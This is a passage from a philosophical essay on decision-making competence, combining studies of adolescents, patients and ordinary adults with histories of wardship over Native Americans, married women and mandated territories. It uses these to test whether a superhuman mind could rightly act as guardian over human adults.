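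The largest of these studies separates reasoning in calm conditions from self-control under pressure. Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, assessed 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries. They measured *cognitive capacity*, which supports calm reasoning, with tests of working memory, verbal fluency and repeating digits backwards. For *psychosocial maturity*, which means restraint in emotional, exciting or risky situations, they combined four measures:

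- a questionnaire about resisting pressure from friends
- a task about waiting for a larger reward
- a gambling game
- a puzzle that recorded how long people thought before their first move

Overall, cognitive capacity rose steeply until about age 16 and changed little afterwards, while psychosocial maturity rose at a steady rate across the whole age range. Cognitive capacity levelled off in every country except Jordan, though in four countries it rose modestly again near the end of the age range. The age pattern for psychosocial maturity varied much more between countries. It levelled off in the twenties in the United States, declined after the mid-twenties in Colombia, and showed no significant age pattern in Jordan or Kenya.

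Icenogle and colleagues recommend two legal age boundaries, one at about 16 for decisions made without time pressure, strong emotion or coercion, and one at 18 or older for decisions that immaturity might distort. The woman who has heard the forecast and taken her time over it is making the first kind of decision. But remembering digits is only part of making such a decision, and the study's participants didn't have to make one about money or surgery.

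Because the study tested everyone once, the 15-year-olds and the 25-year-olds were different people who had grown up at different times. *A Longitudinal Study of Adolescent-to-Young Adult Executive Function Development in Seven Countries* (Folker, Bertrand and colleagues, 2025) instead followed 1,093 adolescents and tested them at about ages 10, 14, 17 and 21. They had to name the ink colour of a word that spelled a different colour, move balls between pegs in as few moves as possible, and say whether a letter had been in a set they had just seen. Average performance improved on all three tasks, but individuals differed significantly in where they started and how fast they improved. The researchers had expected a similar pattern at every site but found large differences. The pandemic kept some sites out of the last round of testing.

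A straight line fitted the ball puzzle results about as well as a curve. For the other two tasks, a curve fitted better, as a plateau would produce. Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues (2023), in *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood*, also found a plateau. According to Folker and colleagues' summary, the 2023 study's four datasets covered ages 8 to 35 and showed rapid improvement between 10 and 15, then stability by 18 to 20.

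Some of this levelling may come from the tests' maximum scores. Nobody could score above 8 on the letter task or above 100 per cent on the colour task, and many scores in the longitudinal study were bunched towards the top. As people approach the maximum, their average score has to level off even if their ability is still growing.

These studies arrived at different ages (11, 14 and 16) partly because they asked different questions. The Dutch researchers asked when a child is able *enough* to consent, while Icenogle and colleagues asked when people stop getting better at certain tasks. Weithorn and Campbell asked whether each age group matched the adults, and they tested no ages between 9 and 14. If all three are roughly right, children can be competent enough for some decisions several years before their abilities level off. The threshold for those decisions then falls while abilities are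 still improving, and the shape of the growth curve doesn't show where.

These results partly answer Schrag's doubt that changes in understanding are concentrated around age 21. Much of the change in calm reasoning seems to happen between ages 10 and 16, so the results don't support a boundary at 18 or 21 either.

These findings also count against the comparative view, which fits ordinary practice only if adults differ from each other less than they differ from children. In Icenogle and colleagues' sample, age explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in psychosocial maturity. If the scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen 16-year-old would outscore a randomly chosen 26-year-old about a third of the time. The study didn't include six-year-olds, who would presumably overlap with adults much less. But for adolescents, no required gap in competence could leave parents in charge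 without also putting many adults under the control of others.

### Patients, healthy people and cut-offs

The best-known study of illness and competence is the MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. In *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III*, Grisso and Appelbaum (1995) tested 75 people in hospital with schizophrenia, 92 with major depression and 82 with heart disease. They matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and similar age, education and occupation.

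The researchers tested three main abilities. For *understanding*, participants heard five paragraphs about an illness and its treatments and explained them in their own words, for a score of up to 10. For *reasoning*, they recommended a treatment to an imaginary patient and solved problems about probabilities and preferences, for a score of up to 14. The researchers tested *appreciation* only in the patients, who said how far they agreed with statements about their own illness and whether treatment might help.

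On average, the schizophrenia patients did worse than their healthy counterparts on understanding and reasoning, the heart patients did about as well as theirs, and the depressed patients were in between. But a minority of the schizophrenia patients accounted for their group's low averages, and about three-quarters did adequately on any one ability. A diagnosis is therefore a poor substitute for testing the person. The study probably understates how common serious impairment is, because doctors kept some of the most disturbed patients out of it.

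How the researchers presented the information also made a large difference. After hearing all five paragraphs at once, the schizophrenia patients averaged 4.74 on understanding and their healthy counterparts 6.09. The researchers then went through the same material again, one paragraph at a time, and the averages rose to 6.18 and 8.40. After the second explanation, the patients did slightly better than the healthy people had done after the first. This is good evidence for English law's requirement to help people decide before declaring them incompetent. The second explanation didn't help everyone, and Grisso and Appelbaum expect that more explanation would do little for a severely disturbed subgroup.

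A purely mechanical test could wrongly class some healthy people as needing guardians. Among the healthy people matched with the schizophrenia patients, 12.2 per cent couldn't say which treatment they would recommend, compared with 2.7 per cent of the patients.

To count how many people were impaired, Grisso and Appelbaum had to choose cut-offs. For understanding and reasoning, they chose scores that fewer than 5 per cent of any healthy group would fall below. They say these cut-offs reflect how rare a low score is, not how much ability a treatment decision requires. In their view, no single number could represent the ability required, because it varies with the illness, the treatments and the likely consequences.

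*Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent* compares two ways of setting a cut-off for the same patients, one based on healthy people's scores and the other on experts' judgement. The table shows its results beside those for the schizophrenia patients in the MacArthur study.

| Patients | Who counts as impaired | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | Anyone with low reasoning | 24% |
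| Schizophrenia | Anyone with low understanding | 28% |
| Schizophrenia | Anyone who scores 3 or less out of 6 on acknowledging the illness | 35% |
| Schizophrenia | Anyone with low reasoning, understanding or appreciation | 52% |
| Alzheimer's disease | Anyone below the healthy-score cut-off on at least one ability | 84% |
| Alzheimer's disease | Anyone below the experts' cut-off on at least one ability | 62% |

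Eight Alzheimer's patients counted as capable under the experts' cut-offs but not under those based on healthy people's scores, solely because the cut-offs differed.

The choice of ability also changes which people are counted as impaired. *Comparison of standards for assessing patients' capacities to make treatment decisions*, which analyses groups of the same sizes and diagnoses as the MacArthur study, found that each test picked out a similar proportion of people but not the same people. A patient may, for example, understand everything about a drug and still be certain that it is poison. The data didn't support legal scholars' suggestion that some standards were simply stricter than others, in which case anyone who passed the strictest would pass them all.

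In that article, "impaired" meant two or more standard deviations below the average of everyone tested. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average.) That is a sensible way to find unusual patients, but it would be a dangerous way to decide who has rights, because it depends on who else is in the population. Suppose a society contains only humans and superhuman minds, and everyone within each group has the same score. Let *p* be the proportion of humans. Every human is then

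√((1 − *p*)/*p*)

standard deviations below the average. This reaches 2 when *p* is one-fifth, so every human would count as impaired once the minds outnumbered humans by four to one. The size of the gap drops out of the formula, so it makes no difference whether the minds score 10,000 or 101. As in Wikler's enhanced city, the woman would lose her standing because a new majority had arrived, but here the tasks of ordinary life needn't have become any harder.

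A cut-off based on what a decision requires doesn't move in this way. But deciding how much ability is enough takes a moral judgement, as den Hartogh pointed out, and no test can supply it. Defenders of the threshold view can accept this, because people above a well-chosen cut-off can have full rights whether or not ability rises sharply at that point. They can't claim that the cut-off is a scientific finding, though, so they still need the kind of reason that Rawls's critics asked for.

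### How far ordinary adults differ

Most of these tests reveal little about healthy adults because they are too easy. In the Alzheimer's study, most of the healthy comparison group got everything right. Comparing ordinary adults requires harder tasks, and in 2007 Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff published a widely used set, the Adult Decision-Making Competence battery.

The battery has six parts. One checks whether people judge the same thing differently when it is described differently. *The Fatalistic Decision Maker* gives the example of minced beef that is either "20% fat" or "80% lean". Another part asks whether people can ignore money they have spent and can't recover. The others test whether they can follow decision rules, assess risks consistently, judge how much they know, and estimate how many of their peers would approve of various kinds of bad behaviour.

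For the original sample, the researchers recruited 360 people in Pittsburgh, aged 18 to 88, through social-service and other community organisations. Besides doing the tasks, participants reported which of 41 bad outcomes had happened to them, such as missing a flight or owing more than $5,000 on credit cards. *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* reanalyses their answers. The researchers scored each person on the percentage of possible bad outcomes they had experienced, leaving out any that couldn't have happened to them, so that someone who had never flown didn't get credit for never missing a flight. People who did worse on the tasks had more bad outcomes.

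This is a problem for the simplest version of Wikler's argument, on which ability beyond what a task requires makes no difference. Nearly all these adults were presumably running their own lives, yet the better decision-makers seem to have had fewer mishaps. A defender of the threshold view should therefore claim only that more competence adds nothing to a person's *rights*, since it may still improve her life.

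The finding doesn't show that the benefit continues indefinitely, because low scorers would have worse outcomes than high scorers whether bad outcomes fell steadily as competence rose or fell at first and then levelled off. It also doesn't show that competence caused the difference, since poorer people may have both less practice with such puzzles and less protection from bad luck. *Competence and Quality in Real-Life Decision Making* adds that personality and motivation also affect how people's decisions turn out, and that scores on the battery are related to general cognitive ability.

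The battery also can't show whether a bad outcome came from a bad decision. The woman could answer every question perfectly and still invest in the restaurant. If it failed, an inventory like this one would record the loss but not that she had accepted the risk because she wanted to try.

Some of what the battery measures also depends on where people live. When researchers adapted it for Sweden, they dropped 6 of the 16 questions about social norms because they considered them inappropriate there, according to *Decision-Making Competence, Social Orientation, Time Style, and Perceived Stress*. In the same article, a person's overall result is the average of her standardised scores on the six parts. A standardised score shows how far someone is above or below the average of the people tested, so it can rank adults but can't show whether the lowest of them has enough competence, or whether the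 gap between the best and the worst is large compared with the gap between an adult and a child.

### Whether assessors agree

Doctors usually decide about competence without these instruments. Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh (2025), in *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR for monoclonal anti–beta‐amyloid antibodies*, report that only 4 per cent of psychiatrists use tools such as the MacCAT. So it matters whether doctors who rely on their own judgement reach the same verdict.

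In *Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimer's disease* (1997), Marson and colleagues filmed interviews with 16 healthy older people and 29 patients with mild Alzheimer's disease. Five experienced physicians, who didn't know the diagnoses, watched the films and judged whether each person was competent to consent to treatment. They agreed on 98 per cent of the judgements about the healthy people but only 56 per cent of those about the patients. Their agreement about the patients scored 0.14 on *kappa*, a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This was not reliably better than chance. Seven of the ten pairs of physicians disagreed significantly.

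This is only one small study, and its patients were in the range where disagreement is most likely. Many cases in an ordinary hospital are easier. In *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment in patients*, Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues (2009) assessed 195 people admitted to a Swiss medical ward. Of the 52 who couldn't consent, 38 were unconscious or severely impaired. A senior psychiatrist identified the other 14. Experienced clinicians on the ward recognised 8 of them, and a questionnaire detected only 5.

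The physicians in Marson's study all watched the same interviews, but they might have disagreed about what the patients could do or about how much ability is enough. *The MacCAT-T* reports that people using that interview score patients very consistently, which suggests that training and a clear procedure can remove much of the disagreement about abilities. But a score doesn't settle whether a patient has capacity, and *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients* notes that without a standard procedure, physicians can differ greatly in what they count as capacity.

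In a recent study, Karneboge and colleagues sought consensus among 21 international experts on what a patient must understand before agreeing to a new kind of Alzheimer's drug. The experts agreed on 88 per cent of the proposed risks and 90 per cent of the proposed benefits. Their list should make assessments more consistent, but other experts could have chosen a longer one, and fewer patients would then have passed.

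A superhuman mind could make the scoring almost perfect. It might know exactly how much each of the 29 patients understood, and how that changed from morning to evening. Five physicians who accepted all its measurements could still disagree about whether a patient who understood half the relevant facts should decide for herself. The mind might also have a view, but it would be a moral view, and accurate measurement wouldn't give that view special authority.

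None of this puts the woman at much risk. The physicians disagreed about people with dementia and almost never about healthy adults like her.

### Measuring the gap

No existing test puts a human adult and a superhuman mind on one scale. The scores of 20, 100 and 10,000 in the savings example are invented, and researchers couldn't replace them with real scores by giving the mind these tests. The mind would score 10 on the MacArthur test of understanding, but the woman might well score 10 too, in which case the test would show no gap between them.

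That tie isn't evidence for the threshold view. The test's designers wanted to know whether patients understood enough to consent, so its scores stop at 10 and don't measure any understanding beyond that. A harder test would give the two different scores, and the battery for ordinary adults already does this for people who would tie on the hospital tests.

Even a harder test might not provide the measurement that the comparative view requires. Subtracting one person's competence from another's makes sense only if a point represents the same amount of competence everywhere on the scale, and none of these tests has such a unit. Scores on the ball puzzle run from 0 to 4, for example, and nobody has shown that going from 1 to 2 takes the same improvement as going from 3 to 4. So no present measurement could show whether a superhuman mind would exceed the woman as far as she exceeds a six-year-old,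 or even what it would mean for the two distances to be equal.

The threshold view avoids this problem, because an assessor can find that a person has enough of certain abilities without having such a unit.

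## Adults who were made wards in the past

Governments have often put whole groups of adults under guardians without measuring anyone's ability. Mill defended one such practice in the opening chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He excluded children from his principle of liberty, along with what he called "backward" societies, whose people he compared to minors. He thought a despot could legitimately rule "barbarians" if the aim was to improve them and the despotism actually did so. He argued that liberty benefits people only once they can improve through free and equal discussion. Before publishing the book, Mill had worked for thirty-five years for the East India Company, which had governed much of India.

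Mill's exclusion is a threshold view, but he applied the threshold to societies instead of persons. An Indian judge who could have argued with Mill as an equal fell below the threshold because of where he lived. Mill also made the exclusion depend on results, so a despot who leaves people no better able to govern themselves is not justified on Mill's terms.

### Native Americans as wards

In 1831 the Cherokee Nation asked the U.S. Supreme Court to stop Georgia from enforcing its laws on Cherokee land. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia*, Chief Justice John Marshall called the tribes "domestic dependent nations" in a "state of pupilage", and compared their relation to the United States to that of a ward to his guardian. He decided that the Cherokee were not a foreign nation, so the Court could not hear their case.

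Marshall was describing how a weaker government depended on a stronger one. He made no finding about how well any Cherokee person could reason, and the Cherokee had just brought a constitutional case to the Supreme Court, which was evidence of their competence. Over the following century, however, officials came to treat individual Native Americans as wards.

The General Allotment Act of 1887, or Dawes Act, divided reservations into individual plots, usually of 40, 80 or 160 acres. The government offered the remaining land for sale as "surplus", according to the National Library of Medicine's *1887*. The government held the title to each plot in trust for 25 years, tax-free, while the owner was supposed to learn to support himself.

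The Burke Act of 1906 let the Secretary of the Interior end the trust early for anyone he considered competent. The owner then became a citizen and received a *fee patent*, a deed of full ownership. He could sell or mortgage the land, and the county could tax it and seize it if he didn't pay. Mistakenly finding someone competent could therefore ruin them, just as the opposite mistake could. *I Didn't Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing* (McMillen, 2025) recounts that officials approved nearly every application for a patent in 1907 and 1908, and found in 1908 that 60 per cent of the recipients had lost their land.

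### How officials judged competence

Franklin Lane, who became Secretary of the Interior in 1913, wanted to release competent people faster. *Competency Commissions and Indian Land Policy, 1913-1920* (McDonnell, 1981) describes the commissions Lane sent out from 1915. The commissioners went through a list of a reservation's residents with the local superintendent, questioned people and visited their homes. Their main criteria were literacy and the ability to support oneself.

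In practice the commissioners were often careless. One of them, John Wise, usually spent fifteen to thirty minutes on a case and occasionally heard more than twenty in a day. The Indian Office, the federal agency in charge, kept no record of what happened to people afterwards, so he couldn't learn how often he was wrong. Another commissioner, O. M. McPherson, described the Kiowa of Oklahoma as barely out of the "blanket state", and mentioned the men's long hair and ear ornaments along with how few adults spoke English.

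Lane also designed a ceremony for handing over the patents. Each new citizen shot an arrow to leave his Indian life behind, placed his hands on a plough and received a purse to remind him to save. When Lane arrived for the first ceremony, on the Yankton reservation in 1916, he found that many of the people due to receive patents had already agreed to sell their land. He withdrew twenty-five names and went ahead with the rest.

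Many people didn't want a patent. Allen Patawa, who had one of the best farms on the Umatilla reservation in Oregon, told Lane that with a patent he might be tempted to sell, and would then lose both the land and the money. Lane replied that the commission had found him competent. Lane may well have been right, since foreseeing a temptation and asking to keep a safeguard against it shows good judgement. But he treated that competence as a reason to take the safeguard away. His standard policy was to send patents by registered post to people who refused them.

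The agent at Crow Creek in South Dakota wrote in 1912 that asking for a patent was evidence of incompetence, because the owner could use the land just as well in trust without paying tax. Morton Colgrove, superintendent of the Coeur d'Alene reservation in Idaho, regarded refusing one as a sign of competence. If both were right, limiting patents to competent owners would have meant giving them only to people who didn't want them. Lane came close to this in his instructions, where he called the competent people who resisted "the very ones we should be sure to get".

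In 1917 the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, Cato Sells, announced that an Indian "as competent as an ordinary white man to transact the ordinary affairs of life" should control his own property. Without the reference to race, that would be a reasonable threshold. But Sells's rules didn't test everyone for it. Able-bodied adults with less than half Indian ancestry would receive full control of their property as far as the law allowed, while those with half or more had to pass an investigation. Ancestry was much easier to look up than ability, but it was a poor indicator of whether a person could manage a farm.

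The Indian Office issued more than 17,000 patents between 1917 and 1920. McMillen puts the total from 1906 to 1920 at over 32,000, covering 4.2 million acres, and estimates that officials forced about 10,000 of them on people who hadn't consented. McDonnell puts the total while Lane and Sells were in charge at about 20,000 patents, covering more than a million acres. She adds that most of the people who received patents then sold their land and became destitute.

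In a later report, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs admitted much of the failure. More than two-thirds of the recipients had been unable or unwilling to hold their own against white buyers, and many had lost every acre. The Commissioner also conceded that ancestry should not decide competence, and that many of the most capable owners were deliberately keeping their land in trust.

### Morris Antelope and the superintendent

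A dispute on the Coeur d'Alene reservation shows how badly a guardian could misjudge a ward. Morris Antelope and several others refused the patents to their land and would not pay tax on it. Antelope argued that their trust deeds promised twenty-five years without tax, and that the government couldn't withdraw the promise without their consent.

H. D. Lawshe, the superintendent by then, was sure that Antelope had got this idea from "some irresponsible person". He told the group in June 1920 that every Indian in the country could meet in council for a year without changing the law. In December the Interior Department's chief lawyer agreed with Antelope, and so did a federal appeals court in 1923, in *United States v. Benewah County*.

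The ruling helped few other people, because the Indian Office decided that anyone who had accepted a patent or mortgaged the land had consented. Many had taken out mortgages only to pay the illegal tax, and some had been away at war or at boarding school when the patents arrived. The government eventually cancelled about 470 patents, fewer than 5 per cent of those it had forced on people.

If the government had left land in trust for everyone who asked it to, it would have prevented a great deal of harm without needing to decide who was competent. Patawa and Antelope understood the protection, wanted to keep it and could explain why, but officials overruled them in the name of setting them free. Letting people choose would not have saved some early applicants, who asked for patents and then lost everything. A defender of guardianship could argue that the government should have protected people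 for longer, and may be right about those applicants.

The patents account for only a small part of the land that Native Americans lost. According to FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*, Native Americans held 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934. Even if they had lost every acre under the patents issued from 1906 to 1920, that would be about 5 per cent of the 90 million acres lost. Much of the rest was "surplus" land. The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 reversed the policy and restored tribal authority over reservations, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center.

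The policy also seems to have raised child mortality. Miller, Shane and Snipp (2024), in *The Impact of United States Assimilation and Allotment Policy*, used census data from 1900 and 1910 to compare tribes and households that went through allotment at different times. They estimate that allotment and assimilation policy raised child mortality by a little over 15 per cent. Hacker and Haines (2006), in *American Indian Mortality in the Late Nineteenth Century*, also linked allotment to more child deaths, but linked the ability to speak English to fewer, with a very small improvement overall. Neither study separates out the effect of judging people's competence, and most of the fee patents came later, but neither found that dividing up the land made the supposed wards healthier.

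### The Osage guardians

The Osage of Oklahoma had kept the mineral rights to their reservation, and oil made them extremely rich. Their income was divided into 2,226 shares called *headrights*, according to the American Bar Association. In March 1921, Congress (1921) passed an act that let competent adults receive their income every quarter but limited the payment to other adults to 1,000 dollars.

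If an Oklahoma county court had declared such an adult incompetent and appointed a guardian, the payment went to the guardian, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Work v. United States ex Rel. Lynn* (1924) confirmed. *Wright v. Lamb*, from the same year, adds that the limit applied only to the Secretary of the Interior. State law and the county court governed what guardians did with the money.

Osage Culture, a website on Osage history, describes the 1921 law as requiring every Osage of at least half Osage ancestry to have a guardian until proved competent. The Supreme Court's summary treats lacking a certificate of competency and having a guardian as separate facts, so guardianship may have been less uniform in practice. The courts appointed local white lawyers and businessmen as guardians, and these men were often well placed to profit from the role.

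Schilling, in an article for History.com, reports a 1924 estimate by the Indian Rights Association that guardians had stolen at least $8 million from the restricted accounts, or about $3,600 for each headright. The association was a campaigning group, and its figure did not come from an audit. But it did not oppose judging Native Americans' competence, since ten years earlier it had urged Congress to set up a commission to do so.

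William Hale, a local landowner, organised the murder of several Osage people to inherit their headrights, with help from his nephew Ernest Burkhart. Burkhart's wife, Mollie, was Osage, and members of her family were among the victims. The National Archives' *Records Pertaining to the Osage Indian Murders, Register of Guardians* gives this account beside a page from the register, which lists the guardians of children and of "incompetent" Osage considered unfit to control their own money.

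The courts were also a weak check on guardians elsewhere in Oklahoma. Gertrude Bonnin, a Yankton Dakota writer also known as Zitkala-Sa, described a hearing about a Native American woman named Martha. The stenographer didn't record what Martha's lawyer said until he asked her to, but she recorded much of the other side's talk about Martha being crazy and having no sense of the value of money. The judge dismissed the case within half an hour. In late 1924 the House Committee on Indian Affairs held a month of hearings for its *Investigation of the administration of Indian affairs in the state of Oklahoma* (1924), in response to a pamphlet by Bonnin and two colleagues.

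### Wives and mandated territories

Under *coverture*, a doctrine of English common law that American states inherited, a married woman had almost no separate legal existence. Her money and movable goods became her husband's, and she generally couldn't make a contract. The jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that husband and wife were one person in law, and that most of the wife's legal disabilities were for her protection.

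Under coverture, an unmarried woman of thirty could own land and sign contracts, but she lost those powers when she married and recovered them if her husband died. Neither event changed her competence, so competence can't explain the rule. Legislatures dismantled coverture gradually, and reformers didn't have to show that wives had become more intelligent. Mississippi passed an early married women's property act in 1839, and an English act of 1882 let wives hold property as if they were single.

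The League of Nations justified wardship on grounds closer to competence. After the First World War, Article 22 of its Covenant placed former German and Ottoman territories under the "tutelage" of "advanced nations", on the grounds that their peoples could not yet stand alone in "the strenuous conditions of the modern world". This applies Wikler's argument to whole peoples, and it is open to the same reply, because the guardian powers had done much to make those conditions strenuous.

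The guardians also had interests of their own. Britain, Australia and New Zealand shared the mandate for the Pacific island of Nauru and owned the enterprise that mined its phosphate, which they supplied to their own farmers at cost. Inhabitants of a mandate could petition the League only through the government they were complaining about.

Former Ottoman territories could expect independence once they were able to "stand alone", but the Covenant set no date, and Iraq was the only mandate to become independent before the Second World War. Most of the others passed to a similar United Nations system. In 1960 the UN General Assembly rejected the original reasoning, declaring that a lack of political or educational preparation should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence. The last territory left the system in 1994.

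### Why wardship was hard to leave

Prejudice and greed explain much of this record, but wardship itself caused some of the trouble. A guardian who manages someone's money also controls most of the evidence about whether that person could manage it. An Osage adult who had never been allowed to spend more than a fixed allowance could hardly prove that she would spend a fortune wisely. Overspending the allowance counted against her, and the guardian could take credit if she lived within it.

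In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill argued that nobody could know what women were naturally able to do while law and education suppressed some of their abilities and artificially encouraged others. He could have made the same argument about the societies he excluded from his principle of liberty.

People also learn to manage their affairs partly by managing them. Allotment was supposed to turn its wards into farmers, but Native American farming declined while the policy was in force, according to a book excerpted on Perlego. This is weak evidence of lost skill, because people can't farm land they have lost. But they can't learn to farm it either, and on Mill's terms a guardianship has failed if its wards learn nothing from it.

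### Would a better guardian have the same faults?

A defender of superhuman guardianship can accept all of this. Lane's commissioners were not vastly more able than the people they judged, Lawshe understood the law less well than Antelope did, and the Osage guardians were often thieves. Their failures don't show that a much wiser and truly disinterested guardian would be wrong to take charge, just as bad surgeons don't show that surgery is wrong. Critics who make the usual complaint, that these guardians were ignorant and selfish, even seem to concede that knowledge and kindness would have made a difference.

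This reply is correct but limited. The historical record shows that what these guardians claimed about themselves was false, but it doesn't refute the comparative view, under which most of them would not have qualified as guardians.

The record does show that sincere people have often been wrong about their own fitness to rule others. Lane and Sells seem to have sincerely believed that people would be better off once they had to support themselves. Blackstone thought the law favoured women. An outsider should therefore want much better evidence than a guardian's sincerity or confidence. This point doesn't apply to the savings example, which assumes that the mind is benevolent and accurate, but it would apply to any real mind and to whoever had built it or was vouching for it.

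A superior and benevolent mind would avoid the crudest failures. It would judge people by their ability, not their ancestry, and it wouldn't need to decide a case in half an hour. It would keep track of what happened to the people it released. It would not steal from the woman or want her land, and it would recognise a good legal argument whoever made it.

A superhuman mind might still mistake difference for incompetence. McPherson noticed long hair because he had a particular kind of life in mind, that of an English-speaking farmer who saved his money. People looked more competent to him the more closely their lives resembled it. A superhuman mind could measure the woman's reasoning perfectly and still assume that a good life is one with few losses, so her wish to try the restaurant would look like a defect. More intelligence wouldn't necessarily correct this mistake, because it isn't about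 any fact that the mind could measure.

Leaving wardship under a superhuman mind could be even harder than it was for the Osage. A certificate of competency was difficult to obtain, but a person could meet the standard for it. On the comparative view, a ward's abilities would have to come close enough to the mind's own, and no amount of learning would make that possible.

A ward's skills might also decline faster under a good guardian than under a bad one, because someone with a dishonest guardian has good reason to learn bookkeeping and someone with a perfect guardian has almost none. A benevolent mind could foresee this and leave her some decisions for practice. But practising only on decisions that didn't matter would not prepare her for ones that did.

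Better forecasts also would not resolve everything Antelope raised with Lawshe in 1920. He objected to the tax, which a wiser official would have spared him. He also objected that nobody had consulted the Coeur d'Alene before issuing the patents. A guardian who knew exactly what was best for them could still have made that decision without asking them.
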